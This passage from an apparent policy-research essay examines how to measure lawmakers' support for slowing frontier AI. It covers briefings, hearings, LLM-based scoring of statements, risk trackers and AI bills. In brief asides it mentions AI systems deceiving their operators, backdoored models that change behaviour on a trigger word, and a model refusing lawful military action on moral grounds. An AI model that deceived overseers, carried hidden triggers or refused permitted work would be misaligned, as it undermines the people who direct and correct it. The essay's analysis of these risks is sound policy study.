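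lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 parliamentarians, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

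The 48.5% rate covers only people who accepted a meeting. About 59 of the first briefings were with MPs or their staff, which is roughly 9% of the Commons. If half of those MPs signed, the share of all MPs who would sign after a briefing could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, by the same calculation as for the national security survey. Around 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed by May 2026.

The share of briefed lawmakers who signed also rose. In May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, it was one in three. By March 2026 it was about one in two, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). If nobody from the earlier briefings signed late, about two in three of those briefed later must have signed. British politicians may have become more worried during that year, but ControlAI had also refined its pitch, signing looked safer once dozens of colleagues had done it, and existing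 supporters were introducing the advocates to people they knew. Because these other changes also affect the signing rate, it can't be used to track opinion over time.

A more basic problem is that briefings are meant to change the attitudes they would be used to measure. Andrea writes that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks from superintelligence but support the campaign by the end of the meeting. Their support may be sincere, but it reflects what officials think just after spending up to 45 minutes with a campaigner, which most officials haven't done.

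The British statement doesn't measure support for restraint either. It mentions the risk of extinction, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. A politician who wants mandatory testing but no slowdown could sign it. ControlAI began arguing for a prohibition as its contacts became better informed. García Martínez reports that some MPs called for one in December 2025, but she doesn't say how many of the MPs she met would support it.

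In the United States, ControlAI has from the start called for a global ban on developing superintelligence. It has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for one since mid-2025. lgonza gives a more exact breakdown of 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. These figures don't show how many of the people briefed agreed, and at most offices the person briefed was an aide.

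Other advocates have published less. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that one of them had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. PauseAI, which wants a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, held a lobbying event in 2026. One participant found the meetings with staffers encouraging but hard to evaluate, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. Most such meetings are probably encouraging but hard to evaluate. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians and their staff are polite and won't tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. She therefore ignores compliments and looks for actions, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event.

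### The April 2026 roundtable

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. The office of Rep. Dave Min, who took part, chose to publish an account of it on his website, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The account names eight members and reports what each of them raised, so they were speaking for the record, even though the headline suggests a private gathering overtaken by dread.

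Their worries also varied more than the headline implies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons about fake pornography of real people. Yassamin Ansari raised energy use and the war with Iran. Min feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on his constituents. John McGuire worried about AI being too restrained, because a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. Eric Burlison praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

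No member in the account called for slowing development. Crane came closest to expressing a fear of catastrophe, but he did so in a question to the panel, after remarking that AI "is not going anywhere". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us and that the government should fund safety research.

### What members told reporters in September 2026

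Warnings from inside the AI industry set off the next round of interviews. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity, and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. According to Common Dreams, Marks said developers keep building AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first.

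Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Axios, 11 September) that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. The table lists the responses he reported, except those of party leaders.

| Member | Response | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (I) and Greg Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Yes |
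| Ted Lieu (D) | Require a human-activated "kill switch" | Not necessarily |
| Ruben Gallego (D) | Create a bipartisan committee on AI | No |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make prudent policy, because "we need AI to flourish" | No |
| Anna Paulina Luna (R) | Hold a special session of Congress | Not specified |
| Johnny Olszewski (D) | Act "with urgency" | Not specified |
| Joe Morelle (D) | Make AI a top priority in the next Congress | Not specified |
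| Greg Landsman (D) | Regulate, since even the industry wants it | Not specified |
| Unnamed senior Democrat | Coxon is wrong, but a committee would be useful | No |

Of the ten policymakers in the article, only Sanders and Casar endorsed slowing AI development. The other eight didn't necessarily oppose it, because the article doesn't show that anyone asked them about a pause. Sanders, Luna and Moran had posted their responses publicly on X rather than giving them in interviews.

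Other reporting from the same days fits this pattern. Senator Amy Klobuchar told Semafor that she was working on "commonsense guardrails". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. An official could now support slowing down without contradicting the heads of the leading companies. On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that there was still no consensus on regulation.

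Some of the calls to act may have started with lobbyists. OpenAI contacted several congressional offices on 9 September and urged members to "act now", according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A member who used similar words two days later might have been frightened by Coxon, persuaded by OpenAI, or both.

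In a separate set of interviews, Axios reporters asked members of Congress and governors whether they used AI, and more than two dozen said never or rarely (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). The article doesn't give the number asked, so it can't show what share of Congress rarely or never uses AI. Representative Frank Pallone first said he didn't think he had ever used it. In a statement sent later through a spokesperson, he compared AI to heroin, which nobody has to try before regulating it, and called for Congress to "rein in this dangerous technology". A researcher who coded only this prepared statement would record much stronger concern than one who coded only his spontaneous reply to a factual question.

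### Are officials more worried in private?

People who work on AI policy sometimes claim that officials are more worried in private than they admit in public. Testing this requires comparing what the same officials say in both settings. A collection of worried private remarks isn't enough, because the officials who made them may express just as much worry in public, and others may express less in private than in public.

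An honest advocate could get the wrong impression. Suppose an advocate meets 25 of 100 legislators.

| Where they express worry | All 100 | The 25 who meet the advocate |
|---|---|---|
| In public and in private | 20 | 10 |
| Only in private | 10 | 8 |
| Only in public | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 60 | 6 |

In the whole legislature, the same number of members, 30, are worried in public as in private. Among the 25 who meet the advocate, 18 are worried in private but only 11 in public. Many of her contacts do hide their concern, as she would report, but she would be wrong to generalize this to the whole legislature.

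Politeness could create the same impression even without this kind of selection, since an official who politely agrees with a campaigner is also suiting his words to his audience. García Martínez therefore trusts only actions, but the most important one she relies on, signing the statement, is public, so it can't show that anyone is more worried in private. Colleagues' wrong prediction that nobody would sign is better evidence of hidden concern, because it suggests that some parliamentarians were more willing to take a stand than others realized. But some signatories may have become concerned only when ControlAI briefed them.

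The unnamed sources in the September reporting mostly suggest the opposite. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A Republican senator told Otterbein and coauthors that several colleagues had a knee-jerk negative reaction to AI, partly because few of them use it, while polls showed voters turning against it. If those colleagues are following their voters, they may be less concerned in private than they sound in public. Some members also objected privately to a new AI committee because it might take over the work of existing committees.

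These few remarks also can't show whether officials' private views differ from their public ones, because readers can't look up what an unnamed official has said in public. Reporters tend to grant anonymity for remarks that would cause trouble if attributed. In a week when dozens of members, most of them Democrats, were calling for action, a Democrat would probably have got into trouble for saying the danger was exaggerated. A member of the president's party might instead get into trouble for saying it was serious, since the president calls it a hoax. A fair test would need confidential interviews with randomly chosen officials, and separate coders to score the same officials' public statements without seeing the transcripts.

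## What can speeches, hearings and posts show?

Most members of Congress leave some public record on AI, including many who would never answer a survey or meet an advocate. Their speeches, hearing remarks, press releases and posts are dated, so researchers can compare what a member said before and after an event. Because these statements are public, they are better evidence of the position an official takes than of what the official believes. Many text analyses measure something easier and don't establish even the official's public position on slowing AI.

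### Counting mentions

The simplest method is to search for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and count the results. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that matched their AI search terms rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, found that mentions of AI rose steeply in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland after ChatGPT's release.

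These counts measure attention, so a legislator who demands a pause on AI adds as much to the total as one who says AI must never be paused.

Keyword searches also return texts about other subjects. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) searched for news about AI risk by combining AI terms with words such as "threat" and "danger". One article it found was about government threats against universities and mentioned AI only because MIT had referred to AI's beneficial uses.

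A low count is also hard to interpret. *Regulating AI* found that 13% of reports by US state AI committees mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of a sample of research papers. The committees may have worried less than the researchers, or may have thought that weapons were the federal government's responsibility.

### Topic models

A topic model sorts texts without preset categories. It finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, groups them into topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Researchers then name each topic after reading its top words and some sample documents.

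The articles grouped under a topic don't always match its name. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* kept a topic in its analysis whose top words included "security", "cybersecurity" and "risk", although only 11 of the 20 articles checked were about AI risk.

Topic models are better at showing which subjects legislators connect with AI than what position they take. Suter and colleagues combined automated analysis with close reading and found that American legislators emphasized defense, while the European Parliament focused on ethical governance and Singapore's parliament on the economy and the workforce. Most topic models ignore word order, though, so they can't distinguish "we must pause AI, not race China" from "we must race China, not pause AI".

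### Reading by hand

Human readers have no trouble with those two sentences but may still disagree about what a speaker meant. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach labeled passages of about three lines and grouped them into themes. One theme, that AI development is inevitable, appeared in both industry testimony and senators' remarks.

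Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. He said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation to slow AI, but his words support only the narrower reading that he didn't expect a pause to happen. Cory Booker had made the same prediction two months earlier. Within two months of his own remarks, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing, which is one step weaker than a pause. Coders need a separate label for "thinks a pause won't happen", or they will count forecasts as opposition.

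In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur found enough statements or bills to hand-label 256 members as critical of AI, positive or mixed. Among them, nearly 70% of Republicans were labeled positive and nearly 60% of Democrats critical. These labels don't measure support for slowing AI, since a member could count as critical for sponsoring a bill to preserve state AI laws, for example.

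Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether their label was right, and anxious press staff called and messaged him. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group as a result. One was Dave Min, who had warned at the April roundtable of a coming "revolution". He replied with a statement that called AI's innovation "exciting in so many ways" and also mentioned safety and jobs. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

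This is unusually direct evidence that offices manage their positions on AI. Min's two statements are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show which was closer to his own view. But a researcher who had collected only one of them would have classified him differently depending on which one it was.

### Scoring by a language model

Researchers can code speeches with a language model by writing the coding rule as a prompt, supplying a speech and recording the model's answer. They can score thousands of speeches this way, but the results depend heavily on how the rule is worded. *TL;QR* (2026) used a model to find European Parliament speeches critical of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Under the rule in its prompt, a speech on terrorism that only says measures must respect the GDPR takes no stance on the law.

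A prompt for restraint would need similar exclusions. The model should answer "no" if a speaker mentions a pause only to reject it, ask about it or predict that it won't happen, or if the speaker wants to pause state laws on AI.

The coding rule should cover each attitude separately, because a single score for "worry about AI" can hide differences between them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used a language model to classify opinions on AI risk. One speaker thought today's risks came more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from overly capable systems. The model classified this view as optimistic about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) but pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems.

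Researchers must also decide how much text to score at once. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) divided 5,019 speeches from European Parliament debates on AI into 19,538 sentences. Scoring short passages can capture a change of argument within a speech, but a sentence that describes an opponent's proposal may look like support for it.

Chueri and Törnberg tested their scoring more thoroughly than most. They withheld the speaker's party from their model, a version of Google's Gemini. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model agreed with that person 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work (a kappa of 0.95). On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, agreement with a second person fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.68. Most speeches are easy to classify, so overall agreement can be high even when agreement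 is poor on ambiguous statements, which matter most for measuring a rare position like support for a pause.

### What parliamentary speeches show about restraint

The answer from Chueri and Törnberg is the closest available, although they studied AI's effects on work and not the danger of losing control of it. They sorted the responses that speakers proposed into four groups:

| Response to AI at work | Share of responses |
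|---|---|
| Enabling and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating and restricting AI | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating workers | 2.3% |

Radical left parties supported restriction most clearly. Greens split evenly between restricting and enabling, and the other party families, including the radical right, leaned toward enabling.

"Regulating and restricting" is a broad category that covers bans as well as rights for workers. Chueri and Törnberg found that its largest topic was protection for copyright, creative work and the media, at 36%. Safeguards against job losses made up 27%, regulation designed to be compatible with innovation 24%, and oversight of automated management 13%. A few speakers may have called for a halt to frontier AI within one of these topics, but it was evidently not a common demand in debates about work.

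Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after adjusting for party family, country and year. Responsibility for the economy may change what politicians think about AI, or it may change only what they find useful to say about it.

No published text analysis of a legislature from 2025 or 2026 seems to report support for slowing frontier AI as a separate category. The closest projects are amateur ones about Congress, but they score concern about risk.

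### Zephaniah Roe's study of Congress

In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI*, an attempt to cover every sitting member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI, and GPT-4o then scored each member on artificial general intelligence (AGI), existential risk and competition with China. Roe compared the scores with a measure of each member's ideology. Rerunning the analysis would cost about $300.

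The existential risk prompt described the most concerned politician as someone who thinks AI is a risk to humanity and "not just the US". This helps keep fear of China out of the score. The scale for China had three fixed points:

- 0 if the member doesn't mention China or thinks relations with it are irrelevant to AI.
- 50 if China is one motive among several.
- 100 if China is the member's only motive and the member treats an AI race as a serious concern.

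This scale measures how much of a member's argument is about China, but not which policy the member supports. A member who cites China as a reason for a treaty and one who cites it as a reason to build AI faster could both score 50.

Roe also averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o assigned to it. If scores of 90 and 30 were equally likely, the member received 60. Averaging reduces random variation, but a 60 may then reflect either a moderately worried member or an ambiguous statement for which both high and low scores were likely.

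Roe found that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and he named 21. His short descriptions allow a count by party:

| Members who take AGI seriously | Democrats | Republicans | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned about safety | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mainly concerned about the race with China | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Ten members of each party took AGI seriously, but most of the members worried about safety were Democrats. Roe saw the same pattern among the highest existential risk scores, although he thought the plot as a whole looked mostly like noise.

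Some of the labels rest on little or ambiguous evidence. Roe notes that Jill Tokuda's label is based on "very limited public statements". For Josh Hawley, he quotes "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which might express fear for humanity's survival or a religious and cultural objection to changing human nature. Roe checked every quotation in his post and spot-checked the scores, which he found reasonable but noisy. He suggested that a more detailed scoring prompt might give much more useful results.

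None of the three scores measures support for restraint, and a high risk score doesn't imply it. Roe lists Brad Sherman as worried about safety. On his office's page about the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Sherman compares the arrival of superhuman AI to the Neanderthals' meeting with our ancestors, and argues that AI may be more dangerous than China or Russia. The remedy he proposes there is to spend "a few million" dollars on research into monitoring AI systems and preventing them from forming their own goals.

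### Members who say nothing

Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, or 28% of Congress, and Roe left them out of his plots. They don't belong in a count of members who have publicly expressed concern, but in an estimate of how many members are concerned, their views are missing data, like those of people who don't answer a survey.

Fourteen members on Roe's list were at least somewhat concerned about safety. If every other member who had spoken was unconcerned, the concerned share of Congress could be anything from 3%, if none of the 151 silent members was concerned, to 31%, if all were. The real range is wider, because some members who talk about AI will hide what they think.

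Whether a member of Congress appears silent on AI depends partly on how researchers search. Mathur found enough material to classify just under half of Congress, while Claude found quotes from 72%. A complete archive would be a better starting point. Dartmouth's *New Tool Tracks What Members of Congress Say and Do* (2024) describes one, America's Political Pulse, which catalogs the public statements of all 535 members every day, including posts and newsletters. With such an archive, researchers could distinguish members who never mention AI from those whose statements a web search missed.

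Legislators also differ in how much opportunity they have to speak about AI. Members of a committee that holds hearings on AI get time to discuss it and staff to prepare them, while a member of the agriculture committee may have no occasion to bring it up. Differences in committee assignments could therefore explain some of the apparent differences in concern.

### The AI Risk Record and DConAI

By November 2026 there were many more statements to collect. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, announced the AI Risk Record, a website that gives members of Congress letter grades for their statements on existential risk. An A or a B means the member has publicly taken catastrophic risk seriously. Amram counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress with one of these grades.

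Claude assigned the initial grades. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but he checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable. A reviewer who sees the model's grade first may also be inclined to accept it, so independent grading would be a stronger check.

Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to become Senate majority leader, got a strong A for statements such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Schumer got a B. Van Hollen's sentence is a very clear statement of risk, but it doesn't address whether to slow AI down. The site also tracks members' positions on four policy topics related to safety. If one of these topics concerns slowing development, the positions could be more useful than the grades for finding support for restraint.

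A similar tracker, DConAI, appeared at about the same time. According to Amram, it covers more topics and has charts of support over time, but has probably had less human review. Both trackers collect posts from X. Amram doesn't give DConAI's scoring rule, and its charts are hard to interpret without it. He has suggested merging the two projects.

### How an accurate scorer can be wrong half the time

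Suppose that 50 of 500 members have expressed serious worry about AI, and that a scorer classifies 90% of both groups correctly.

| | Worried (50) | Not worried (450) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as worried | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 405 | 410 |

The scorer flags 90 members, or 18% of the total, although only 10% are worried. Half of those flagged are not worried. Wrongly flagged members outnumber missed ones because there are nine times as many unworried members as worried ones.

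If *h* is the share of worried members the scorer flags and *f* is the share of unworried members it flags, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Here the corrected share of worried members is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. The correction works for the total but doesn't show which of the 90 flagged members were flagged by mistake. For only one in ten flags to be wrong, the scorer would have to classify about 99% of the unworried members correctly.

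To use the formula, researchers need to know *h* and *f*, which means having people code a random sample of members without seeing the model's answers. Neither Roe nor Amram reports such a test. Roe's scorer must have had a false-alarm rate below 10% on AGI, because a 10% rate would have put about 36 names on his list through false alarms alone, and the list has only 21. But even a 2% rate would account for about seven of those 21. If Amram's House grades were right for 90% of the members who deserved an A or a B and 90% of those who didn't, about 34 of the 120 members with those grades would not deserve them, and about ten members who did would have been missed.

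### Why 20 and 162 are not a trend

The counts of roughly 20 members in January and 162 in November differ in almost every way, so they are weak evidence of an eightfold increase in ten months.

| | Roe, January 2026 | Amram, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a member had to take seriously | Artificial general intelligence | Catastrophic risk |
| Members covered | Those then in office | For the Senate, those in the next Congress |
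| Where statements came from | Web search | Sources including posts on X |
| Scorer | GPT-4o | Claude, then a person |
| Human checking | Spot checks | Nearly all senators, fewer House members |

Amram and Roe measure different things, so the larger count doesn't simply add more members to the smaller one. A member who worries that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon might get a B from Amram without taking AGI seriously. Six of the Republicans on Roe's list took AGI seriously but were mainly concerned about China, so they might not get a B.

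A change in scoring alone could create an apparent trend. In the example above, if the share of worried members doubled from 10% to 20%, the share flagged would rise from 18% to 26%. If nobody's position changed but a looser scoring rule doubled the false alarms, the share flagged would rise from 18% to 27%.

Concern among lawmakers very probably grew in 2026. IAPP reported in September that, after several cyber incidents, fears were growing that developers could lose control of frontier models, and that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals. Jacob Coxon's warning the same month gave members another reason to speak. But such events also prompt members who were already worried to speak, so even a perfectly measured increase in worried statements would overstate the increase in worried members.

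To measure the change, a researcher could remove the dates from the same members' statements in both periods, shuffle the statements and score them all with one prompt. Amram plans to update his site every week, so researchers could compare its future grades over time if the rubric and sources stay the same.

### One hearing, read closely

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which covers competition with China, heard three witnesses, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), is a good test of these methods because members talked about losing control of AI more than they usually do.

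A keyword search for calls for restraint returns misleading matches. The word "pause" appears once, when Clark needed a moment to choose an answer. "Moratorium" appears because Darin LaHood asked about the proposed ban on state AI laws. Two members used the word "slow", Dusty Johnson when he repeated a witness's warning about losing momentum and Shontel Brown when she talked about slowing China.

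Coding four statements separately for risk, restraint and competition gives a clearer picture.

| Member | Statement | Catastrophic risk | Restraint | Competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | American or Chinese AI "should not be released until we know it is safe" | Yes | On release, not development | Not in this statement |
| Dusty Johnson (R) | Anyone who feels no urgency isn't paying attention, and "We have got to win" | Unclear | No | Yes |
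| Ritchie Torres (D) | The US should pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project | No | No, he wants speed | Yes |
| Jill Tokuda (D) | Could a loss of control by any state, "including our own", create an independent AI actor? | Yes, as a question | No | No |

All four treat AI as momentous, so a loose scoring rule could group them together even though Torres wants to reach superintelligence first and Tokuda fears that nobody could control it.

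Krishnamoorthi's statement is the hardest to classify. He was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to humans. If the bill is read as a testing rule, it would not restrict development. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that nobody knows how to make AGI meet such a requirement. If so, enforcing it would amount to a ban on AGI. Krishnamoorthi may not have intended a ban, since he ended his opening statement by describing "how America wins".

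Nathaniel Moran's remarks show why a coder needs to read the whole exchange. He worried that AI systems would soon do their own research and development in ways people can't always control. When Beall called this the red line where the danger starts, Moran agreed. On its own, his agreement sounds like support for a limit, but he had asked how the United States could "best harness" automated research while keeping it from China, and he finished by repeating that America had to win the race.

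Two experienced readers judged the hearing differently. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Zvi also saw some excellent questions, but thought that most of the talk was orchestrated rhetoric about beating China. Transformer concentrated on the most striking passages, while Zvi went through the hearing speaker by speaker. For example, Transformer's quotation from Johnson ends a few sentences before "We have got to win". Scoring each member by their strongest statement would therefore favor Transformer's impression, while averaging over all remarks would favor Zvi's.

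The choice of hearing matters at least as much. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* describes an earlier hearing with "almost zero mentions" of catastrophic risk. At a committee set up to study China, nearly everyone will mention China, so its members may get a higher China score for that reason alone.

Automated scoring of the transcript can also go wrong. One answer, evidently Beall's, appears under Johnson's name, so a program would credit a witness's opinion to a member. Carlos Gimenez and Greg Stanton are listed as present but did not speak. Torres, who described a race for superintelligence, is missing from Roe's list of members who take AGI seriously. Claude may have missed the remark, or GPT-4o may have given it a low score.

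### Whose words are they?

Much of what members say at a hearing is prepared for people outside the room. Krishnamoorthi brought posters and played two video clips, one from the *Matrix* films. He also displayed "the question that my staff asked" Claude and a Chinese model, to compare the two. Tokuda raised the loss of control at the end of her time and asked for written answers. A reader can't tell from the transcript whether she wanted the answers or wanted the question on the record.

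A question that staff wrote is still evidence of a member's public position, since the member chose to read it aloud. It is weaker evidence that the member understands the issue or would think of it unprompted. A member's replies to answers may be more revealing. For example, when Clark explained how hard it is to detect an AI system that behaves normally until a trigger word changes its behavior, Neal Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

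Press releases are further removed from the member, and language models may now write part of them. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, examined 146,239 congressional press releases for em dashes without spaces around them, which language models use heavily. About 13% of releases contained one in 2021 to 2023, compared with 25% in 2025. The share also rose within offices that were in the data throughout. New staff could explain part of the increase, and Czuma treats the result as exploratory because one of the checks planned in advance failed.

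For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record through software that detects AI-written text. The software classified about 3% of floor speeches as largely written by AI, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", which members submit in writing. Researchers who want members' own words therefore have reason to give more weight to speech than to submitted text.

Decker also had Claude rate the ideology of these texts. Within both parties, Claude rated the AI-written ones as more socially progressive, by about 30% of the gap between the parties, even after he adjusted for the member's own ideology. He thinks this reflects the models' writing style and which texts offices choose to write with AI, because he found no similar effect on substantive bills. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI drafting also changes how worried a statement about AI sounds. If it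 does, switching writing tools could make an office seem more or less concerned about AI even if nobody there had changed their mind.

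## What does putting a name to a bill or a pledge show?

Staff write most bills and many speeches, but everyone who signs a bill backs the same text. A researcher can read that text, place it on the ladder of policies, and see who signed and when. A signature therefore shows what an official supports more clearly than a remark at a hearing does, but it shows little more about why they support it.

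### Who may sign, and what it costs

The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor. Any other member of the same chamber may cosponsor it, on the day it is introduced or later, even if they aren't on the committee that will consider it. Cosponsors need the sponsor's cooperation because the sponsor submits the names. Some sponsors who want a bill to look bipartisan add cosponsors only in pairs, one from each party.

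A House member can't cosponsor a Senate bill, so senators look for an ally to introduce a companion bill in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) loosely described Greg Casar, a House member, as a cosponsor of Sanders's bill.

Signing takes a little staff time, and a House member may cosponsor hundreds of bills in a two-year Congress. The larger drawbacks are political, such as annoying a donor or the party's leaders, and depend partly on whether anyone expects the bill to advance.

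Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in each Congress, and only a few percent become law. Committee chairs choose which bills their committees consider, party leaders choose which reach the floor, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for passing an AI law before the midterm elections as "essentially shut" by mid-September 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with a critical mass of support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", arguing that the United States would lose its edge over China. A member who signed a bill to pause AI that month could therefore be fairly sure of never facing the consequences of a pause.

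### A signal to colleagues or a message to voters

Political scientists have explained cosponsorship mainly as a signal to colleagues or as an appeal to voters. In *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel argued that members sign bills largely to inform one another. Most legislators know little about most bills, but they can use the names on a bill to judge quickly what it would do and who would vote for it. Kessler and Krehbiel studied when House members signed bills in 1993 and 1994, and found that the timing fitted signals to colleagues better than appeals to voters.

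In *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House* (2003), Gregory Koger used interviews with members and staff as well as cosponsorship data. He treated cosponsoring a bill as a way to take a position without waiting for a vote.

A member may sign both to signal to colleagues and to please voters, but the two motives have different implications for measurement. She has some reason to be accurate with colleagues, since she will need them to believe her next time, but to please voters she needs only to know what they like.

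In *Commitment and Consequences* (2013), William Bernhard and Tracy Sulkin studied House members who cosponsored a bill and then voted against it. These members later found it harder to recruit cosponsors for their own bills, which suggests that colleagues treat cosponsorship as a promise and remember who broke it. But members risk this penalty only if the bill gets a vote, so the finding gives the least reason to trust signatures on bills likely to die in committee, such as those to restrain AI.

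### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

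The bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so it doesn't create a power to block unsafe models. A developer who took part, supplied the materials and received an alarming report could still release the model. The prohibition also covers only release outside the company, so training and internal use could continue. The bill therefore belongs on the testing rung. It might accidentally delay releases for a short time, because the prohibition has no delayed start date but the department has 90 days to set up the program.

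The bill includes stronger measures only as subjects for study. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A senator could put her name to the bill because she wants those options or because she thinks a study will delay them.

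The bill also covers several different worries. The "adverse AI incidents" the program would look for include loss of control, AI systems that deceive their operators, use by terrorists, and significant erosion of civil liberties or "healthy labor markets". Sen. Josh Hawley's office presented it as a way to track threats to national security, civil liberties and labor. In September 2026, Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it", Roll Call reported. This is a mild description of a bill that mentions nationalization, but perhaps a useful one for a Republican whose president calls the danger a hoax. In a joint letter the same month, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, according to Solender.

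The bill gained only one more cosponsor in its first six months, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, dates her signature to 19 March 2026. Her signature fits Kessler and Krehbiel's theory well, because she sits on the Commerce Committee, which has the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) pointed out that she chairs a subcommittee and might now have enough influence to get the bill considered. Six months later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote.

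According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to cosponsor the bill. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was working on a competing AI bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That gave Republicans on the committee an obvious reason not to cosponsor Hawley's bill, whatever they thought of AI testing.

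### The data-center bill and its many purposes

Sanders introduced S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, on 25 March 2026 with no cosponsors. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers at once. Congress could lift the halt only by passing laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
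- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the companies' wealth is shared with the public.
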